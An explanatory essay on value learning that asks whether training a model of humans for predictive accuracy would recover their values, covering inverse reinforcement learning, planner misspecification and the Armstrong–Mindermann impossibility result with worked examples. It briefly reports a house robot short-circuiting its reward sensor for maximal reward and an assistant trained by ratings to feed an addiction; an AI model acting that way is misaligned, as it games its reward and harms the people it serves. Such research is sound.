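# Is there one right model of humans from which predictive training would recover human values?

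## The question and what it assumes

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to get an AI system to learn human values from data, so that nobody has to write them down. People cannot state exactly what they value, just as they cannot state exactly how they recognise a cat in a photograph, and an AI that acts on a crude written summary may do things its designers would hate. "Values" here has a fairly ordinary meaning. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats values as psychological facts, each one an outcome paired with a number for how much the person cares about it, and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference" if they like.

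The data consist mostly of behaviour, and one obvious way to infer values from behaviour is to use a human model, which has adjustable parts and predicts what a person does or says. Designers outline the model in advance, with one part for the person's beliefs and another for the person's values. They adjust the parts until the predictions match the person's recorded behaviour, then read the values off the part labelled "values". Adjusting a model only to make its predictions of observed data more accurate is called predictive training.

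In 2019 Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about value learning, described how he was giving up the belief that the right model of humans, trained only for predictive accuracy, would learn human values. He leaned towards thinking that no such model exists, because any model flexible enough to capture what people value would also be flexible enough to predict them in a way quite unlike how people think about each other.

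### A lottery ticket and a seatbelt

A man buys a lottery ticket every Friday and drives home without his seatbelt (Steiner used both habits as examples). A record of his behavior contains the tickets and journeys but not what he wants. His wants are a latent variable, which nobody observes and a model has to infer from the record.

The simplest model of a human is a perfectly rational agent. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in two million chance of winning $1 million, so it returns 50 cents on average. A rational person who buys it must be getting at least $1.50 worth of something else, so fitting the model puts a value of at least $1.50 on holding a lottery ticket. By the same logic, driving without a seat belt must be worth the added risk of death. Steiner objected that an AI built on such a model would treat lottery tickets and driving without a seat belt as goods to preserve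 into the far future. It would also have to treat humanity's survival as a minor matter, because people do so little to secure it.

So the designers add a second adjustable part, the factor *m* by which the man overestimates his chances. Let *v* be the value in dollars that he puts on the ticket for its own sake. The model now predicts a purchase whenever

0.5*m* + *v* ≥ 2.

If *m* is 1, *v* must be at least 1.5. If *m* is 4, *v* can be zero, and the man wants only the money and is bad at odds. Both settings predict his purchase every Friday, so his values are underdetermined: several answers fit the data equally well. The ambiguity arises because the model with two adjustable parts is more expressive than the rational-agent model, which means it can represent more functions or mechanisms, depending on its settings. Steiner thought that models with clear values are psychologically unrealistic,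 and that with every allowance for laziness or bias, what a person does determines less closely what the model implies the person wants.

False beliefs, like biases, make it harder to infer a person's values from their behavior. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. Evidence that Ben hates anchovies would make a mistake the more likely explanation. De Font-Reaulx is hopeful that an AI could infer much more than this, because a person's values are related to each other. A woman who gets a flu shot presumably values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu, so an AI could infer some of her values from others, including values she has never had a chance to show. These inferences rule out some explanations of behavior if the AI already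 models people in terms of beliefs and values. Whether predictive training would produce such a model is a separate question.

The general form of the difficulty is easy to write down. Let *x* stand for a person's circumstances, *y* for the choice and *z* for what the person wants. A model with a latent variable computes

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*z* p(*y* | *z*, *x*) p(*z* | *x*),

and predictive training raises the probability of the choices *y* that people actually made. Nothing in the procedure checks *z*. One can even drop *z* and predict *y* straight from *x*, in what economists call a reduced-form model. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, warns that labelling *z* "the utility function" does not turn it into one. There is a guarantee in the friendly case. If some setting of the model matches the process that produced the data, then training for accuracy recovers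 the correct distribution of *z* as the data grow, subject to technical conditions. One such condition is that different settings make different predictions, which the lottery model already violates. And where no setting matches the true process, so that the model is misspecified, the guarantee lapses altogether.

### What the hope asserts

Steiner's old hope combines three claims that can fail separately. The first is that some model of humans has a part that represents what the person wants, not just something that tends to accompany it. The second is that training the model to predict accurately makes that part match the person's real values. The third is that designers can act on the result without making any further choices of their own.

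In the lottery example, the existence claim seems to hold, at least for one habit, because the model has a part that represents values, *v*. The selection claim fails because a man who loves tickets and a man who misjudges the odds would leave the same record. Even if extra data showed that the man exaggerates his chances by a factor of 3.4 and gets 30 cents' worth of fun from the ticket, those two numbers would not determine whether an AI working for him should buy him tickets, explain the odds, or find him some cheaper fun.

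Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes this point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The AI is given unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, meaning the full rule for what the person does in every situation. It must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open even on these terms. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets the AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs an account of which decisions were mistakes, and the usual rule that more accurate models are better doesn't help identify them. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic about inference but leaves a similar question unanswered, which is whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health.

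### Steiner's argument

Steiner gave his reason for doubt in a single sentence. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A human model can learn human values only if it is expressive, because behaviour departs from values in so many ways.
2. Every model that expressive can also predict people in some other way, without representing their values as values.
3. Accuracy does not tell these two kinds of solution apart.
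4. So no human model is right in the required sense, which is that predictive training alone would bring it to human values.

He reported this as a growing suspicion and gave no proof. The premises are also not equally well supported. The case for expressiveness is strong, and the lottery ticket example is nearly enough to make it. The claim about *every* sufficiently expressive model is much bolder, since it covers models that nobody has built. Its clearest support is an extreme case. A simulation of the man's atoms, which nobody could actually run, would predict his Friday purchase without containing any wants. But there are many levels of abstraction between atoms and wants, and *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, a response to another alignment researcher's plan for value learning, argues that training for predictive power with plenty of resources pushes a model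 towards a lower level than the one people use. If that is correct, the unwanted solution would predict better than the intended one, rather than equally well. But this argument is about a limit. It doesn't settle how close any actual system comes to that limit, or whether a careful designer could build a model that allows for human irrationality but not for shortcuts.

Different models can predict the same data equally well. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one whose members pick an option with probability 0.8 and one whose members pick it with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts that half of all people pick the option, but it is badly wrong about the members of both groups. A record of who belongs to which group would expose the swap. Steiner's premise requires a stronger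 example, in which a rival model would still fit whatever behavioural data the designers collect.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how well large amounts of data identify the vision model that produced them. They fitted each of 20 neural networks, through an adjustable linear transformation, to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial judgments, as noisy as real ones, and refitted all 20 to predict them. If predictive accuracy identifies the underlying mechanism, the network that generated the judgments should predict them best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgments, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Comparisons that allowed less adjustment identified the source more reliably but predicted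 human judgments worse.

This supports Steiner only in part. Guessing would have found the right network 5% of the time, so accuracy was very informative about the mechanism, and it became more informative as the data grew. The task also concerned the similarity of pictures, which is far removed from values. In Steiner's favor, the true source was always among the candidates, which is never the case when the data come from real people.

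### Three meanings of "right"

If the "right" model of humans is the most accurate one, then it is a simulation of their atoms, which contains nothing we could read values from.

The right model might instead be the one that matches the mechanism in the brain. A model can predict behaviour accurately without doing this. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in *Not Even Wrong* about Centaur, a language model trained further on the choices of some 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. They regard it as a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. But a model could be faithful to neurons and still leave values hard to find, so this sense of "right" doesn't quite fit the hope of recovering values from predictive training either.

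Steiner wanted a model that matches how people understand one another, in terms of beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The man's unbelted drive counts as a mistake only within this kind of description, because he does not want to die and is taking a pointless risk of it. A description of his atoms contains no conflicts or errors. One could also describe him as a perfectly rational agent who assigns high value to whatever his atoms do next, without getting any prediction wrong. *The AI is the model*, a later essay by Steiner, concludes that there is no single true utility function to assign to a human being, and no single true level of abstraction at which to look for one. If so, the standard for a right model has to come from people's habits of interpretation, and a record of behaviour does not obviously contain it.

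### Overfitting and regularisation

Steiner found a reason not to despair in ordinary machine learning. Neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters than a problem requires, so their training is underdetermined too. They can overfit, matching the training data ever more closely while getting worse on new data. Yet in practice they generalise well. Engineers set some data aside and stop training when performance on those data peaks. They also use regularisation, an added penalty that steers training towards solutions with some desirable property besides accuracy. Perhaps value learning could start from a large, expressive model of humans and steer it in the same way.

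Research since 2019 has made the comparison more favourable. The picture Steiner relied on, in which performance on new data improves and then deteriorates, turns out to be incomplete. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes networks that fit their training data perfectly and still do very well on new data, and connects this to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method prefer one of several models that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends putting an extremely flexible model together with a mild preference for simple solutions. His running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

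loss = −log p(*y* | *f*(*x*, *w*)) + Σ_*j* γ^*j* *w_j*², with γ > 1.

Here *w_j* is the coefficient on the term of order *j*. If the data points lie on a straight line, this model can fit them with countless wiggly curves, but training settles on the line because it has the smallest penalty. This matters for Steiner's argument because an expressive model's ability to represent an unwanted solution does not mean that training will find it. His conclusion holds if training selects for accuracy alone, which no actual training method quite does.

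Steiner thought the preferences built into ordinary training methods would not point precisely enough towards the intentional stance. The usual regularisers are crude. One penalises large parameters, and another switches off random parts of the network during training. Human ideas of belief and desire are fuzzy and complicated, and he saw no chance that such tools could pick them out, although he thought the experiment worth trying. The problem also differs from overfitting. An overfitted network performs poorly on new data, but a model of humans that predicts people in an alien way may perform perfectly well on it, so testing on held-out data will not catch this.

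Favouring simpler models does not obviously help either. In a follow-up, *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner grants that people may use the intentional stance because it is efficient, but doubts that it is the only efficient solution, since the psychological models people apply to one another have changed over history. A cost function that favoured the human way of seeing people would have to be far more elaborate than any standard regulariser. Designers would probably have to obtain it by machine learning, and would then need to make sure that this additional training had learned the right thing. Steiner did not know how to stop this regress. His tentative answer was that the training would have to make explicit use of the fact that people want an AI to think of them as they think of each other, an idea he later developed in a series of essays. In the last, *Goodhart: Endgame*,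 he argues that choosing a human model should mean learning how people want to be modelled.

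## Models that assume how wants lead to actions

Researchers usually deal with the ambiguity in the lottery example by assuming they know how a person's wants lead to actions, then working backwards from the actions to the wants. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy, or from a sample of the actions it produces, and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the problem in 2000, and Russell became the best-known advocate of using the method to teach AI systems human values.

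To infer a person's wants from their actions, an algorithm needs a planner, a map from a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Designers choose it in advance, and training adjusts only the reward function.

The simplest planner is perfect optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest reward. A more forgiving one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are merely more likely:

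P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*a*)).

Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for action *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best action as β grows. If an action has later consequences, the formula uses the total reward the person can expect after taking it instead of *R*(*a*).

Noisy rationality is also the usual assumption when AI systems learn from people's ratings. Here it means that a rater usually, but not always, prefers the better of two answers. In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who has worked on human models for many years, called noisy rationality "completely wrong" but sometimes useful.

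### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose that someone who wants to quit smoking still smokes on 80% of the occasions when a cigarette is on offer. Write *d* for the reward of smoking minus the reward of abstaining. Under noisy rationality,

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β*d*) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

With β = 1, *d* is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model therefore implies that this person values smoking more than abstaining, and an AI that relied on it would keep supplying cigarettes. A different β would change the size of *d* but not its sign. Assuming perfect optimality does not help either, because a perfectly rational agent would smoke on some occasions and abstain on others only if the two had exactly the same value. That model therefore implies indifference.

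A more realistic planner would leave room for craving. Let *b* be a push towards the cigarette that is no part of what the person wants. Then, with β = 1 again,

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *b*))),

and the 80% tells us only that *d* + *b* = 1.39. Perhaps *d* is 1.39 and *b* is zero, and the person likes smoking. Perhaps *d* is −2 and *b* is 3.39, and the person would much rather quit but has a strong craving. Both settings predict the same behaviour on every occasion. Another year of observation would pin down the 80% more precisely, and therefore the sum, without dividing it up. Nor would it help much to watch the person in new circumstances. If a price rise cuts smoking to 60% of occasions, the sum drops to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which is just as hard to divide as 1.39 was.

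Steiner noticed this tension between clear values and realistic psychology. If *b* is fixed at zero, the model gives a definite but wrong answer about what the person wants. Leaving *b* free makes the psychology more believable, but then the model can't determine what the person wants.

The same problem arises if the person rates an AI assistant. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan describes someone who would like to be rid of an addiction but dislikes being told, in the moment, not to give in to it. The person's ratings would train the assistant to feed the addiction. Dragan favours keeping AI systems uncertain about the reward function, because this stops them from deciding too early which feature of an answer people liked. But she doesn't think this uncertainty solves the problem, since systematically biased feedback still leads to wrong inferences.

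### Accurate predictions and wrong explanations

A planner can leave out other things besides craving. Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which a model misjudges what people can do, what they know or what they are working towards. If a model assumes that people know everything relevant, it infers that someone who walks to a café that has already closed wanted a walk. Someone may take a drug that is widely known not to work because they falsely believe it works, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want the side effects. A model that ignores forgetting may infer that a man who keeps forgetting his passwords likes resetting them.

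Even identifying an action can depend on an unstated theory of the mind. In one example, an attacker strikes an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the pilot's blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that video doesn't record, so an algorithm that sorts the footage into actions has to assume an answer.

Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. Finishing the paper brings her a reward *R*, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans had her put it off until the last possible day, as people often do with things they care about. They then used two models to infer *R* from her choices.

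One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days in which she relaxed, it gave a very high probability that *R* was less than 1 and that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally did the work, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of *R* returned roughly to its starting value. The other model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate drawbacks and rewards, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

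So a more realistic planner can lead to better inferences, but the second model did well because its designers had specified what sort of mistake to look for. In that model, Alice wants to finish the paper and the delay is her mistake. A model in which she wants to relax, and the last-minute work is a mistake made in panic, could presumably explain her behavior over the same nine days.

A wrong explanation can even have an advantage in training. Suppose that someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal might bring it below 99%, and training for accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that understanding the goal should improve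 predictions of the details, such as which boring task the person does next, but they are not reassured. Linguistic theory similarly implied that models of language should represent grammatical trees, yet models that treated text as little more than a chain of words were better at predicting the next word.

The available records make long-term goals especially hard to infer. Internet companies have brief records of many people, and when they follow one person for years, they see only what that person does online. A student's browsing history might contain months of lecture notes but no trace of the exam or internship the notes were for.

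A complete policy would fill these gaps, but it wouldn't solve Christiano's easy goal inference problem. Even with the smoker's complete policy and unlimited computing power, an AI would still need a way to tell which cigarettes were mistakes. That requires an error model, the part of the planner that describes how people depart from rationality. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

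The error models in use are very simple. Some assume random noise in the observations of a person's behaviour, and others assume the person chooses at random but is more likely to pick better actions. Christiano thinks these models are good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people hoped for. He expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. Cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

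### If the planner is known

A right model of humans does exist in a limited sense. If designers knew a person's true planner, they could usually infer a great deal about the reward function from the person's behaviour. In the smoker's case, someone who knew that *b* was 3.39 could subtract it from 1.39 to get a *d* of −2.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and proves that this happens exactly when one or more of three kinds of change turn one function into the other.

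The simplest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like switching from dollars to cents. Another moves reward from one time to another at the person's own discount rate, the rate at which rewards lose value with delay. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each day of waiting, an extra 900 today and a loss of 1,000 tomorrow cancel out, so adding both to the same course of action doesn't change what the person would do.

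The remaining change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. If winning is worth 1,000,000 to the man with the lottery ticket and losing is worth nothing, then at odds of one in two million the ticket is worth 0.5 on average. If he instead dreads winning, valuing it at −999,999, and gets 1 from every losing ticket, the average is still 0.5, so he buys the same tickets.

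If a person is noisily rational and the designers know their β, discount rate and circumstances, the person's behaviour leaves only these shifts through time and between outcomes undetermined. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so the designers learn everything they need to advise the person in those same circumstances. They learn less from a perfectly optimal person, whose behaviour reveals the best policies but not the order of the rest. A little noise helps because it shows how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

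The guarantee does not hold in new circumstances. If the odds in the lottery improve to one in ten, the man who wants to win will buy more tickets and the man who dreads winning will stop, but their earlier purchases do not show which man is which. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard planners can guarantee the right policies after a change in the effects of actions or in the discount rate, even if the planner is exactly correct. This matters for value learning because a powerful AI could do things for people that they could never do for themselves.

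### Small errors in the planner

In practice the assumed planner will be wrong, and some errors matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate proved that if we only want the person's best policy, assuming noisy rationality gives the right answer as long as the person has some chance of taking each action and, in every situation, is most likely to take the best one. Somebody who picks the best option nine times out of ten and otherwise chooses at random satisfies this condition, although the formula for noisy rationality doesn't describe them. The smoker fails it, because the smoker's most frequent choice is the worse one. The result therefore covers many kinds of carelessness, but not addiction or any other bias that makes a worse action the most likely one.

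To recover the ranking of all policies, designers who assume noisy rationality can be wrong about the value of β but nothing else. Designers who assume perfect optimality can't be wrong about anything. Under a third standard planner, maximal causal entropy, people trade some reward for unpredictability, and designers who assume it can be wrong only about the weight on unpredictability. For nearly any sensible planner, including these three, designers must get the discount rate and the effects of actions exactly right to guarantee that they find even the best policy.

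Under these results, small errors in the planner could still lead to only small errors in the reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two of them rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart, so picking a reward function at random would typically give an error of about 0.5. They proved that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

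The two payments from the earlier example show why. If a reward keeps 90% of its value to a person with each day of waiting, 900 today and −1,000 tomorrow cancel exactly. An AI that assumes 89% calculates a net value of 10. If the payments are a thousand times larger, it calculates 10,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. The person's behaviour doesn't reveal whether the payments are part of the reward function, so the AI could infer a reward function that includes the larger payments.

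An error about what people believe their actions will do can have the same effect. In one of their examples, each step on a grid may slip diagonally, so a person who steps right is equally likely to land to the right, above right or below right. One reward function could give 1 point for each of those landings, while another could take away 1 point for landing directly to the right and give 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point for a step right, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. But on a grid where nobody slips, the first gives 1 point for stepping right and the second takes 1 away.

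Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any planner in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, someone who smokes on 50.1% of occasions behaves almost identically to someone who smokes on 49.9%, but we would infer opposite preferences if we assumed noisy rationality.

All of these are worst-case results, and the worst cases can be odd. The smokers in the last example barely care either way, so an AI that confused them would do little harm. In the discounting example, the closer the assumed rate is to the true one, the larger the cancelling payments must be to matter. A designer might reasonably rule out such reward functions in advance, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates could avoid some of their negative results, but it is hard to do this without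 also ruling out the true reward function. A designer could also realistically assume the wrong discount rate, since published estimates for people vary widely.

### Tests with better human models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too found a bad worst case, in which a tiny error in the human model leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. But to construct it, they had to disturb the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. They then looked for conditions under which a better human model guarantees a better reward function, and proved that

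expected reward error ≤ (2/*c*) × model error.

The reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred settings of the reward function. The model error measures how far the assumed probabilities of a person's actions are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, and Dragan later said that the assumption "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

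Their experiments fit the hopeful picture, since the reward error stayed small when the model error was small. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby resting place and a more valuable goal beyond dangerous ground. Some overestimated their control over where they stepped, and others cared too little about the future. The result also held in a video game about landing a spacecraft, both for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for players who were still learning.

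The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then shifted the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards the network's play. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model became more like the real players.

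*Human irrationality* (2021) supports the case for better models and suggests that they needn't be perfect. Dragan, Lawrence Chan and Andrew Critch simulated people with various biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Assuming noisy rationality when the person had some other bias severely damaged inferences about what the person wanted. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias greatly improved them, even when its strength was set wrongly. For short-sighted people, a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness still did much better than noisy rationality.

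The hopeful and pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the rewards that cancel out and the shifts of reward between outcomes that Skalse and Abate rely on. Hong and colleagues' experiments were also far simpler than value learning. The unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers knew its true value because they had set the task, so they could check that a player who crashed short of the pad had been trying to reach it.

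Nobody can check the smoker's reward function in that way. The smoker's case is well behaved in the sense Hong and colleagues care about, because an error of 0.1 in *b* leads to an error of just 0.1 in *d*. But we can't tell from any record of the person's smoking how large the error in *b* is.

### Where the planner would come from

Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and AI. Designers can make planners more accurate by adding known biases or learning them from data, but Skalse doesn't believe they will ever remove every error, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

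Even a complete cognitive science might not supply the planner. Suppose it found a circuit in the smoker's brain that adds 3.39 to the pull of every cigarette. Somebody would still have to decide whether the circuit belongs in the planner, as a craving that gets in the way of the smoker's wish to quit, or in the reward function, as part of how much the smoker wants to smoke. The theorems about known planners apply only after somebody has made this decision, which is most of what value learning was meant to find out. Designers could instead try to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to make that work.

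## Why behaviour alone fits every set of values

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked how much a person's behaviour could reveal about their planner and reward function together. They assumed, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, that the observer knows the person's policy completely. Even then, they proved, the person could have any reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations would not lead the observer to the right answer. Part of that argument is a theorem and part is a conjecture, and most of the disagreement since has been about the conjecture.

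### A very short proof

In their setup, there are finitely many states and actions, a policy picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Write *p*(*R*) for the policy that planner *p* produces from reward function *R*. The planner and the reward function are compatible with a policy π if

*p*(*R*) = π.

All compatible pairs predict the same action in every state, so no observation of the person can favour one of them over another.

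For any policy π and any reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so the pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to some compatible pair.

Designers may want to exclude a planner that ignores its input because it seems like a cheat, but to do so they need some view of how wants lead to actions. They can't get that view from the policy, because this planner fits the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. The result also confirms Steiner's suspicion in the most extreme case. If a human model can use any planner, its predictive accuracy is no evidence of which reward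 function is right.

### Four explanations of a tired evening

Suppose a person can either exercise or watch television, and always exercises when rested and watches television when tired. Many people would guess that this person wants to exercise but can't face it when tired. The table gives that explanation and three others, all of which predict every choice correctly. It lists the rewards for exercise first and those for television second.

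| Pair | Rewards when rested | Rewards when tired | Planner | What a helper does on a tired evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant exerciser | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the better action when rested and the easier one when tired | Gets the person to exercise |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Exercises when rested and watches television when tired, whatever the rewards | Has no reason to do anything |
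| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Leaves the television on |
| Contrary | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Gets the person to exercise |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and contrary pairs degenerate. Anyone could build them for any policy without knowing anything about the person. For the greedy pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and assume the person chooses the higher reward. For the contrary pair, we reverse the signs of the rewards and assume the person chooses the lower one. The two reversals cancel out, so both pairs give the same behaviour.

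The greedy pair treats every habit as something the person wants. That doesn't look absurd in this example, because resting when tired is often a sensible thing to want, but it would also mean that a man who drives home without his seatbelt wants to drive unbelted. The contrary pair leads to the same advice as the ordinary guess on a tired evening, but on a rested morning a helper who believed it would hide the person's running shoes to stop them from running.

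Watching for longer or running an experiment, such as moving the television or offering a prize for exercising, won't separate these explanations. Either would just add states to the table, and since a policy covers every state, we could rebuild all three degenerate pairs for the larger table.

### How badly a helper can do

A helper who acts on the wrong reward function may do little harm or a great deal. Let *V*_*R*(π) be the person's expected total reward if the helper follows plan π and the person's true reward function is *R*, and let *V*\*_*R* be the expected total from the best possible plan. The helper's regret, *V*\*_*R* − *V*_*R*(π), measures the harm.

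If the true reward function is −*R* instead, every gain turns into a loss of the same size, and the regret is *V*\*_−*R* + *V*_*R*(π). Adding the two regrets together gives

(*V*\*_*R* − *V*_*R*(π)) + (*V*\*_−*R* + *V*_*R*(π)) = *V*\*_*R* + *V*\*_−*R*.

The helper's plan has cancelled out, leaving the gap between the best and worst possible plans under *R*, because the best plan for −*R* is the worst for *R*. If we pick the *R* that makes this gap largest, the gap equals the most regret any plan could have. The two regrets then add up to this maximum, so they can't both be less than half of it, and every plan risks at least half the maximum regret. Studying the person first doesn't help, because their behaviour is compatible with both *R* and −*R*.

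Suppose that for someone who is tired in the evening, exercise is worth 1 and television −1, or the other way round. A helper who insists on exercise will have a regret of either 0 or 2. A helper who tosses a coin will have an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no amount of observing the person's behaviour can guarantee a lower one.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the same bound for an AI system whose reward signal is unreliable. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot could dismiss that reading as false and bake cakes instead, but if any reading might be false, perhaps the reward for cakes is the false one. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to the machine learning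 conference NeurIPS as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer complained that the regret theorem was hardly new and advised them to give more weight to their results about simplicity.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar bound for an AI that relies on an archive of passive observations, however long. Suppose two worlds would produce exactly the same archive but call for different actions. The AI's chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it chooses wrongly half the time or more. The bound doesn't apply if the AI can intervene, if it has good reason to exclude one of the worlds, or if the person reliably states a preference (whether real statements are reliable enough is a separate question).

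These are all worst-case bounds. Few people who exercise regularly secretly hate it, so a helper who ignored that possibility would usually do well. But the helper would be relying on a belief about what people tend to want, and the theorem shows that this belief can't come from the policy.

### Assumptions inside the methods that work

Researchers do sometimes succeed in inferring preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann re-examined an experiment by Owain Evans and two colleagues, in which simulated people walked around a small grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. The program inferred much of what the walkers liked and how they planned. But it was limited to six possible planners, which combined three styles of planning with either full or partial knowledge of which places were open, and none of them was anti-rational. Even with so few planners, some of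 its conclusions left open whether the walker's decisions were very noisy or the walker had failed to foresee being tempted by a nearby doughnut shop.

Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried the experiment without such a list. Shah described it in an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI alignment research. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it together with the reward functions on the behaviour of simulated people in grid worlds. When matching that behaviour was the only aim, the planner and rewards together produced the right actions, but an agent that pursued those rewards earned about zero true reward on average, as one would expect from randomly chosen rewards. Shah noted that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but evidently this wasn't enough to find the true rewards. To do better, the researchers had to assume either that people are close to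 optimal or that the true rewards are already known for some of the tasks.

Economists reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. Without further restrictions, a person's choices do not determine their rewards, beliefs and discount rate, even given a formula for how these lead to choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this identification problem. One solution is to treat the rewards as known and infer the beliefs, for example by assuming that a server in a match gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

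Stronger assumptions about how people choose let an observer infer more about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choices disappears with practice. That is enough to identify the person's preferred action in each state, but in general not how the person ranks the other actions. Assuming noisy rationality gives guarantees about the whole reward function, but it is a much more specific claim about people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods based on behaviour alone need strong assumptions of this kind.

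### Choosing the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann are best known for arguing that choosing the simplest compatible pair does not solve this problem. In machine learning, a mild preference for simple patterns is usually enough, as when Wilson's polynomial fits a straight line. That is why engineers seldom worry about the many theorems showing that nothing can be learned without assumptions.

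Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A row of a million nines has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. The length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could have a one-letter command for some enormous object. They therefore assumed a reasonable language, in which a few basic operations take up little space, including applying a planner to a reward function, reversing a sign and picking the largest of several numbers.

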